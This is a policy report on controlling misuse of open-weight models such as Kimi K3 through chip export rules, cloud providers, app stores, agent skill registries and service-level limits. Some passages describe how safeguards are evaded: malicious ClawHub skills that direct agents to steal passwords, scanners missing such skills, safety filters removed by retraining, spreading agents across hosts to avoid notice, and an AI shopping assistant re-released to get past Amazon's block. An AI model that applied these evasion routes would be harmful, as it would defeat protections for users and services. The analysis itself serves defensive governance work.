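The latest rule took effect on 19 November. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule should stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the requirements. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

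The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or a linked group. In the earlier example, 672 H100s could hold 10,000 agents running K3. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for those agents without triggering the rule, though far too few to train the next frontier model.

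The same rule deleted the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. That category never covered published weights, so removing it does not affect K3. US export law now affects models like K3 mainly through controls on the chips that run them.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have obtained American chips by smuggling them and by renting them abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This combined figure is a poor measure of how much computing power was obtained illegally, because many companies regarded foreign rental as legal before November, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's new statements about past arrangements contestable.

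Renting alone gives China a very large amount of computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign computing power that China uses remotely at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast was published in October, before the new rule, and the rule could make it much too high. The rule is weeks old, and nobody yet knows how many data centres will get licences or stop serving Chinese customers.

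Criminal cases have grown far beyond the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes described. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). If the servers cost about $40,000 per chip, that would be more than 60,000 chips. In December prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the case. They allege that the group set up replica servers for American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China, and that some customers had ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). In a separate case, federal agents arrested a Californian company owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

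PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that the executive allegedly worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed and say Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

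These cases expose a weakness in the first of the four properties. A data centre is easy to see from above, but a chip in a crate is not, and replica servers can fool an inspector who counts them. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. This would help with chips sold after the law took effect.

Nvidia is also an awkward gatekeeper in Kraakman's terms, because it profits from the sales it is supposed to police. Grunewald points out that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years insisting there was no evidence of smuggling while the company lobbied to sell more chips to China.

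### China's own chips

Even with smuggling and rental, Chinese companies have much less hardware than their American rivals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

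Huawei's output shows a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It will make about 1.5 million AI chips to Nvidia's 6 million, and its newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300.

Huawei is making progress by building larger chips, linking thousands of them into one system and, from 2030, stacking layers of circuits. But export controls keep its manufacturing partner from buying the machines that make the densest chips, and Chinese replacements probably won't be ready before 2030. Somala and Bye therefore expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then. On this evidence, the controls on chipmaking machines have worked better than those on finished chips. The machines are much harder to smuggle because they are huge, there are few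 of them, and they need their maker to service them.

The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by months, a smaller gap than in hardware. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the model gap could reach nine months as controls tighten. Distillation, better algorithms and rented chips probably all help to explain why models lag less than hardware.

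A chip shortage that makes it hard to train a new model may leave plenty of hardware for running an existing one. Horinger has about 105,000 chips with 128 GB of memory each. Thirteen of them could hold K3, so the site could in principle hold about 8,000 copies. But a company can still lack the hardware to serve the public, as Moonshot did when it had to stop taking new subscriptions. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. While that lasts, hardware limits how widely people can use a model, even one whose weights are free.

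### Controls while a model is running

Most rules based on computing power apply to training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a developer can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold.

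Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found that commercial providers already use the technology for 15. These include metering each request, identifying customers, filtering outputs, limiting how fast a customer can send requests and shutting off a deployment. Using secure hardware to prove that a particular model produced an answer is about two to three years from ordinary use. Proving it mathematically, which wouldn't require trusting the hardware, may take five to ten years.

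The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. They also apply only to large commercial services. What happens elsewhere depends mostly on who controls the machine:

| Measure | Large hosted service | Many small hosts | User's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | In use | Each host sees only part of the activity | None that an outsider can see |
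| Customer identity | In use | As weak as the least careful host | None |
| Output filters | In use, though some users get past them | Each host chooses its own | The user can remove them |
| Request limits | In use | The user can divide the work among hosts | Only the speed of the hardware |
| Proof of which model ran | Two to three years away | Possible if the hosts adopt a common standard | Only if the owner cooperates |
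| Off switch | In use | Every host has to act | Seizing the machine |

Even on hosted services, technical safeguards may not stop a determined opponent. Ansari tested each measure against 12 combinations of an opponent's role and ability. Output filters were adequate in two combinations, partly effective in five and inadequate in five. No measure was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Someone who retrains a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, though limits imposed by the surrounding platform can survive.

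The main difficulty with small hosts is that each sees only the agents it runs. A customer could run 500 agents with each of 20 hosts, and no host would notice the fleet of 10,000. Sharing records could reveal the fleet, but it would also expose a great deal about what lawful customers do with AI. When people run agents on their own computers at home, no provider keeps records, so regulators would have to rely on email services, payment firms and others that the agents still need.

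### Limiting scale and limiting possession

Chip controls can limit how much someone does with a published model, but they can't take the model away. They help less when a harm requires little computing, and this is true even of some harms that depend on volume. If a gaming card running a small model produced 1,000 tokens a second across all its tasks, it could write more than 400,000 scam emails of 200 tokens each in a day. The scammer would be limited by the supply of email accounts and banks willing to handle the money long before being limited by computing power.

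Limits on scale matter more when the work is long and needs a strong model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could easily pay for one exploit, but attacking a thousand programs at that price would cost about $1 million and use many chips. Letting a model reason for longer or make more attempts also takes computing power, so someone with little hardware may get worse results from the same weights.

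A limit on scale offers almost no protection against someone trying to make a pathogen once a capable model fits on a home computer. A few hundred long answers might total a million tokens, which the same card could produce in about 17 minutes. If the only capable model were as large as K3, that person would need to rent a set of servers or use someone else's service, and a provider would have a chance to notice. Hardware requirements may therefore provide some protection for months after a dangerous model comes out, until a smaller model can do the same thing.

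The limit on scale also weakens over time. Epoch AI found that the price of a token from models of equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If the hardware cost of running a given number of agents fell as fast, the gaming cards needed for 10,000 agents would go from $1.5 million to about $150,000 in two years, which many criminal groups could afford.

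## Cloud providers and model hosts

Kimi K3 needs about three servers, which hold 24 data-centre chips in total. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $720,000. If renting costs $3 per chip per hour, the total is about $1,700 a day, so a buyer would have to keep the chips busy for more than a year before buying cost less than renting. Most people who misuse a model of this size will therefore probably go through a company that rents out servers or runs the model for them. How much the company can notice depends on which of these services it sells.

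General cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out computers, and customers decide what to run on them. A company that serves a model through an API, as Anthropic does with Claude and several hosts do with K3, receives every prompt and produces every answer, so it can filter them and link them to an account. Repositories such as Hugging Face distribute model files. They can take down a model's page or require people to log in before downloading, but they can't see what happens to the files afterwards. Some companies do all three, and may read every request to one product while knowing almost nothing about how customers use another.

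### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives companies that rent out computing power four roles in AI regulation. As securers, they protect customers' model weights from theft, though current measures probably wouldn't stop a well-funded state. As record keepers, they log how much computing power each customer used, so that investigators can consult the records after an incident. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether they are using the machines as they say they are. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

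Providers already hold much of the necessary information. They collect names, card details and internet addresses, although customers can fake many of these. Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and are very hard to fake. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep their systems running, and some track how busy each chip is. They normally can't inspect the customer's code or data.

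These records can reveal roughly what kind of work a customer is doing. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data with one another, with little traffic to the outside world. The records also set an upper limit on the amount of work:

most operations possible ≈ chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a customer who rents 24 of them for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) can do at most about 6 × 10²² operations. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is about 160 times higher. A provider looking for frontier training could safely ignore this customer, yet the same servers could run 360 agents on K3 under the earlier assumptions. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for the few companies that build or deploy frontier models and deliberately excluded small customers,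 so it helps much less against someone misusing a published model.

Automatic classification doesn't solve this problem. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at telling ten AI model designs apart, using records from a research computing centre. They warn that real workloads are more varied and that a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose 10 jobs out of 10,000 deserve investigation, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both those jobs and the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the jobs that deserve investigation, along with about 500 that don't. Even a perfect classifier of this sort would show only that a customer was running a language model, which is no evidence of fraud.

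Providers can easily cut off an account, but blocking a particular model on rented machines is much harder. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered it impossible without looking at the customer's code or data. If a government banned American firms from hosting K3, it could check companies that advertise access to the model and repositories that list it. But a cloud provider might not know that a customer had loaded K3 onto a rented server.

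### What the law requires

On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud providers. The department published a detailed proposal three years later. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would require providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers and report large AI training runs, and would let the Commerce Secretary restrict customers from particular countries.

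The department has not finalised the proposal. The AI law database AGORA lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The think tank ITIF supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. One difficulty is that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign unless it checks everyone or takes their word for it.

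| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer checks | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Proposed in January 2024, not finalised |
| Customer screening for licensed chips | Recipients of certain AI chips in China and Macau | In force since January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 |
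| Remote Access Security Act | Companies offering remote access to controlled technology | Passed by the House only |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | American hosts | Reported in September as under consideration |
| Procurement bans | Government bodies and their suppliers | Enacted |

The customer checks that the United States has adopted so far are part of its chip export rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter seeking a licence to send certain chips to China must show, among other things, that the recipient will screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

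The November rule went further by narrowing an exemption for cloud computing. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy the same chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. It may still change, since the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

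This rule covers customers according to where they are based, regardless of what they do. A Chinese fraud gang renting 24 chips would be far below the licensing threshold, and the rule doesn't apply to one based in Ohio.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, whereas the November rule works through controls on the chips. According to Baker McKenzie, the bill would apply where the use of a controlled item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate has not passed it, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

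In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, renewed his call for a broader duty, under which the government would require cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). A provider that already checks its customers gains when competitors have to do the same, as with the DNA suppliers that asked for mandatory screening. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, so Microsoft's support doesn't show that the burden would be light for everyone.

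### Chinese models on American servers

Sharma described in September how the Trump administration, after K3 came out, considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) pointed out that a complete ban would be almost impossible to enforce because people can download the weights.

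Hosting liability would be easier to enforce, but it could make misuse harder to investigate by pushing hosting abroad. The police can get an American host's records with a warrant, but would often need another government's help to get a foreign host's records. Allowing companies to host the model on condition that they verify customers, keep records and filter dangerous requests would preserve more of this oversight.

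The restrictions Congress has enacted apply to the government's own purchases. Sharma notes that the annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such bans are easy to justify, because a government can choose its own suppliers and a model is much easier to replace than physical equipment. The programme to remove Huawei and other Chinese equipment from rural American networks is still unfinished after six years, with approved costs of $4.98 billion. Procurement bans protect government systems but leave private users free to choose K3, though they might reduce private use a little if contractors prefer to maintain one product for all customers.

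K3's licence could make American sanctions more effective, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model. If the Treasury prohibited dealings with Moonshot, a large American host could not sign or pay for such an agreement, so it would have to stop selling K3 or breach the licence. Smaller hosts don't need an agreement, and sanctions would barely affect people running copies privately.

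### What happened when hosts withdrew service

Hosts have often cut off customers for reasons unrelated to AI, and the results varied a great deal.

| Customer | What led to the withdrawal | How quickly it came | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | A senator's staff questioned Amazon about leaked diplomatic cables | One day | Returned within hours on European servers |
| Parler, 2021 | Violent posts around the attack on the US Capitol | Four days | Returned with another host after about five weeks |
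| An Israeli military intelligence unit, 2025 | A newspaper investigation into mass surveillance | Seven weeks | Reportedly moved its data before the cut-off |
| Aeza Group, 2025 | US sanctions for hosting cybercriminals | Immediate for American firms | Moved part of its network to another company |

WikiLeaks was easy to move because it mostly published documents. Within about a week, supporters put up more than a thousand copies of the site. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material it didn't own, and denied that it had acted because of the senator's inquiry. Nobody had obtained a court order, so the episode raises the same concern as the sheriff's campaign against Backpage.

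Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, had a harder time because it needed a working service for millions of accounts and several other suppliers dropped it at about the same time. Amazon had sent it 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler came back on 15 February 2021 with a smaller American host. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later studied the online activity of a large panel of Americans and found that Parler's users had become more active on similar sites and that their total activity on such sites didn't fall. Losing its suppliers badly damaged Parler but apparently did little to reduce the use of fringe networks.

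Microsoft's case supports the claim that a provider can learn a lot without reading customers' data. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands, and found support for parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The records were useful once journalists had told Microsoft what to look for, but an earlier review had found no evidence that the military was using its technology to harm people.

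Aeza was itself a host, called "bulletproof" because it ignored complaints about its customers. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 1 July 2025 for serving ransomware and data-theft groups. By November the Treasury had found that Aeza was using a British company, Hypercore, to move its internet addresses, and had sanctioned Hypercore too. The European Union sanctioned another host, Stark Industries, in May 2025, but Stark had already started moving its network to other companies, apparently after the plan to sanction it leaked. The sanctions raised these hosts' costs but did not stop them from operating.

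A bulletproof host could in principle run K3 without filters and sell access to criminals. It would need far more specialised chips than an ordinary criminal website does. Sanctions would make those chips harder to buy, and so may delay such services more than they delayed Aeza.

Someone who rents access to K3 can change hosts much faster than Parler did, because many hosts sell the model through similar interfaces and OpenClaw can switch between them automatically.

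Companies also withdraw models for commercial reasons. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls for laws that would stop model providers from discriminating against customers who compete with them. Such laws would have to allow urgent safety suspensions. They would also need an independent reviewer, since a company could otherwise call a commercial decision a safety measure.

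### Accounts that AI companies banned

Companies that serve models can see much more misuse than general clouds can, but they have often discovered it late. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, a small number of which the group had already breached. Anthropic judged the group to be backed by the Chinese state. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims. A month before the detection, Anthropic had reported banning a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000.

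In both cases the ban came after the first break-ins, but it could still prevent later ones. Anthropic used the records to reconstruct the attacks and warn the victims.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams, influence campaigns and hacking groups. Such counts are hard to interpret because more bans could mean more misuse or better detection, and the companies don't know how many attackers they missed. There is also no good public count of how many banned users came back under another name or switched to an open model.

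How much a ban achieves depends on how soon it comes and how long the attacker needs to get a new account:

share of time lost = days to replace the account ÷ (days before the ban + days to replace it)

If an attacker's account lasts ten days and takes one day to replace, the attacker loses 1 day in 11, or 9% of the time. Detecting the misuse after one day would raise the loss to 50%, as would an identity check that made each new account take ten days to get. With both, the attacker would lose 91% of the time. These figures are invented, and an attacker who already has several accounts would lose less, but identity checks and fast detection are probably much more effective together than either is alone.

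Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. A spokesperson said this applies only to a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The check gives wrongly suspected users a way to clear themselves. It does much less to stop someone from opening many accounts, as the Chinese laboratories that copied Claude's abilities did. Checking everyone would make that harder, but would also create a large store of identity documents and exclude some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

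### Foreign hosts and private servers

Customer checks seem more practical for people who rent servers than for everyone who uses a chatbot. If each check cost $14, which is what DNA suppliers paid for a human reviewer, it would add less than 1% to the first day's rent for servers that can hold K3. Detecting false companies and hidden owners would cost more, but far fewer people rent servers than use chatbots. A duty to check customers who rent at least eight H100s, enough for a trillion-parameter model, would cover many private deployments that the November rule doesn't cover. It would mainly help the police find the person responsible for misuse, because the provider still wouldn't know what the model was writing.

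Heim and colleagues stress that unless other countries adopt similar rules, customers will move to places with weaker ones. Lawful companies may not want the trouble of using an unfamiliar foreign cloud, and their contracts may bar them from sending data abroad, but these obstacles matter less to fraudsters. American rules could reach some foreign hosts through the chips they buy, but hosts that already have enough chips, or use Chinese ones, have less reason to comply.

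Checks can still help against fraud and other harms that depend on volume, because switching hosts takes time and a criminal who needs thousands of agents has to keep paying for computing power. They protect much less against someone seeking help with a pathogen, who may need only one careless host or a few hours on rented servers. A host that filters K3's answers might refuse, but a cloud provider that rents out the machines would see an ordinary customer who used them briefly and paid in full.

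## App stores, extension registries and the services agents use

A cloud provider may not know what a customer's model is writing, but the website that receives the messages can read them. App stores, which supply phone software, and registries, which supply add-ons for agents, deal directly with users. Websites, app stores and registries can all refuse service without knowing where the model runs, although people can often get what they want elsewhere.

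### How app stores remove software

Apple and Google distribute most phone apps outside China. Their stores check apps with automated tools and human reviewers before listing them. If a store later removes an app, new users can't download it and existing users get no updates, but installed copies usually keep working.

Apple and Google can also disable apps remotely. In 2011 Google deleted malicious apps from about 260,000 Android phones. In 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had misused, and Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working. Disabling an app remotely comes much closer to halting it than removing it from a store does, but both companies have mostly used this power against malware and developers who break their rules.

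Removing an app from app stores restricts its use much less than shutting down the service behind it, as TikTok's brief ban in the United States showed. A 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Penalties were up to $5,000 per user, and TikTok had about 170 million American users. TikTok went offline late on 18 January 2025, hours before the deadline, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The service returned the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google didn't restore the app until 13 February, once they had a written assurance from the Justice Department. Until then, people who already had the app could still use it, so the removal mainly kept out new users. About six days before the app returned to the stores, TikTok also began offering Android users a download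 from its own website.

On 2 October 2025, the Justice Department demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an iPhone app that let people report sightings of US immigration agents, saying it endangered the agents. Apple removed it within a day. The app had more than a million users and no Android version. American iPhone owners have no easy way to install apps from outside Apple's store, so after the removal almost no one who didn't already have ICEBlock could get it. No court had found the app illegal, and its developer, Joshua Aaron, sued federal officials that December.

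### Grok and the "nudify" apps

In January 2026, people on the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to edit photos of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or very little clothing. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their app stores. Both apps stayed, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. X first limited the image feature to paying subscribers and then said it would block such edits. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California had opened investigations by then, so it is unclear how much the pressure on the stores contributed. But when the developer hosts the model, a threat of removal can achieve more than removal itself, because changing the model also affects people who use it on the web.

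The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, then looked for other apps that could undress people in photos. It searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the results on pictures of AI-generated women. It found 64 such apps, 38 of them in both stores. It published a second investigation in April, and Android Authority (2026) reported the figures.

| Published | Apple | Google Play | Combined downloads | Combined revenue |
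|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 47 apps | 55 apps | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | 18 apps | 20 apps | 483 million | $122 million |

These download counts greatly overstate the number of people making fake nudes. Many of the apps are general video generators or face-swapping tools, and most of their users probably never make fake nudes with them. The fall in the number of apps is also hard to interpret, because the two investigations may have searched differently.

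Both stores already banned such apps, so the main weakness was compliance. After the January investigation, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps and Google removed 31. Some developers also tightened their filters once the investigators contacted them. The stores could presumably have found the same apps with the same searches, but they have a reason not to look hard, because they take up to 30% of what users spend in an app. Apple had also shown an advertisement for one of the apps to people who searched for "nudify". In April the stores' search suggestions still led people to such apps, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Ending those suggestions and advertisements would cost the stores little and inconvenience hardly any lawful users.

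### What the stores can't reach

People who can't find a nudify app can use a website instead. In 2025 the publication Indicator studied 85 nudify sites and found that they had a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. App stores can't block these sites, but other services can restrict them. For example, 54 of the sites let visitors log in with a Google account, which Google could have refused. Removing nudify apps from stores is still worthwhile against casual misuse, since one of the apps in Apple's store was rated suitable for nine-year-olds.

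Android users can also install apps from outside the store, which is called sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that it would require the developers of these apps to verify their identities, and after complaints it promised an exception for experienced users. Verification makes a developer easier to trace but doesn't give Google's reviewers a say over what the app does.

The European Union has deliberately weakened Apple's control through competition law. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, has required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones. Apple still checks their apps for malware, but it can't impose all of its own store's content rules. In February 2025 one of these stores began offering a pornography app that Apple would not have allowed in its own, despite Apple's public objections. The law is meant to stop Apple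 from using its position to overcharge developers and shut out competitors, so a government that wants to use app stores as a control point has to give up some of that competition.

App stores cover almost none of the agents that people run for themselves. Apple could cut OpenClaw users off from their agents only by removing WhatsApp or whichever messaging app they use to send instructions, which would affect vast numbers of people who have never used an agent.

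### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

OpenClaw's nearest equivalent to an app store is ClawHub, its public registry of skills. A skill is mainly a text file of instructions for a task, and only about one in ten includes program code. The agent follows the instructions with whatever access its owner has given it, so a malicious skill may be able to read the owner's email or passwords. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub originally let anyone upload a skill, and it added a way to report bad ones only after researchers had found hundreds.

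The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which disguised password-stealing software as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. By 16 February, Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, although the malicious share had fallen below 8% as the registry grew to more than 10,700 skills.

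ClawHub responded by scanning skills and blocking downloads of those it judged malicious. It used VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, and its own automated reviewer. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues analysed the verdicts on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May. The registry had labelled 206 of them (0.3%) malicious and 37.8% suspicious, meaning that someone should review them before trusting them.

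The fall from 12% to 0.3% doesn't measure the effect of scanning. Koi's researchers checked their findings by hand, whereas an AI model assigned nearly all of the registry's labels. By May, ClawHub had also removed many of the skills from the first campaigns. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, warn against using the labels to estimate how common malicious skills are.

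A comparison of three scanners on skills from ClawHub found that they rarely agree. The scanners were VirusTotal, one that looks for risky patterns in code and text, and one that uses AI to judge what a skill would let an agent do. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. If ClawHub blocked every flagged skill, it would lose more than half of its registry. If it blocked only those flagged by all three scanners, it would miss at least 192 of the 206 skills it considers malicious. A registry therefore needs people to judge the disputed cases, and with more than 25,000 suspicious skills that would take a large staff.

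Some malicious skills also got past the scanners. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that were still available between February and May. Two delivered password-stealing software, and another steered users towards financial products that earned its author a commission. Other researchers had publicly reported one of the five in March, but it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Both sets of findings help to advertise Koi's security product, which Palo Alto Networks sells, but the deletions suggest that ClawHub accepted Unit 42's findings.

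Extension registries can protect agents' owners much better than they can protect everyone else. Removing a skill that harms the people who install it works well, because they never wanted a malicious skill and won't look for it elsewhere, though attackers can upload it again under a new name. Removal works less well when the user is the one causing harm. For example, ClawHub labelled one skill malicious because it promoted ways for agents to get past websites' checks for bots, even though it posed no obvious danger to whoever installed it. Someone who wants such a skill can get it from another user or write a new one, since it may be only a few pages of text.

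### Conditions set by websites, email services and banks

An agent has to use someone else's service to send an email or order a product, and the provider of that service can set conditions regardless of which model the agent runs on.

| Control | How it works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Login permissions | The user lets the agent do some things, such as read email, but not others, such as send it | An agent that has the user's password |
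| Rate limits | The service caps how much each account can do in a given time | Someone with many accounts |
| Approval | A bank asks the account holder to confirm a payment on another device | A payment that a fraudster has talked the holder into |
| Blocking | The service refuses traffic that looks automated | An agent that behaves like a person in an ordinary browser |
| Agent identifiers | The agent presents a label that says who is responsible for it | An unlabelled agent that passes for a person |

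Rate limits work particularly well against harms that depend on volume. By the earlier estimate, a model running on a single gaming card could write more than 400,000 scam emails a day. A personal Gmail account can send about 500 a day, so the scammer would need about 800 accounts to send them all. Getting and replacing those accounts could easily cost more than running the model.

A service's controls cover almost all use of its own accounts, because nobody can move money out of a bank without going through the bank's systems. But a fraudster who can't get into accounts at a careful bank will try a careless one, so much of the benefit to the careful bank's customers comes at the expense of other people. An attacker who wants to damage one particular power company can't switch targets, so good login security there reduces the risk directly.

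### Amazon and Perplexity

Website operators who want to keep AI agents out may get little help from American law. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the assistant became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon alleged that it had blocked the assistant that August and that, within a day, Perplexity had released a version that got past the block.

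In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept Perplexity's AI shopping assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned it on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The federal computer crime law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool, so the shopper is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

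The decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never connect to Amazon. A court could reach a different result for an agent that runs in the cloud and visits the site directly. That would give developers a reason to move their agents onto users' machines, where outsiders have the least control over them.

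The same court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case has gone back to the district court. Amazon can still set terms of service and try to block the assistant by technical means. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because it earns a lot from advertisements that a shopping agent may ignore. A stronger right to exclude agents would help sites prevent fraud, but it would also make it easier for large retailers to block tools that their customers want.

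### Labels for agents

Amazon also complained that Comet's assistant presented itself as an ordinary browser. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier. A website could then look up what kind of system an agent is, who is responsible for it and whether it has caused problems before. Chan and colleagues think businesses could encourage adoption by refusing to deal with agents that have no identifier. Earlier that year, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and others had treated identifiers as one of three measures, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

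OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, so a website can check that they come from OpenAI. The website can't learn from the signature which customer sent the agent or what that customer wants, but OpenAI has records that could at least identify the customer.

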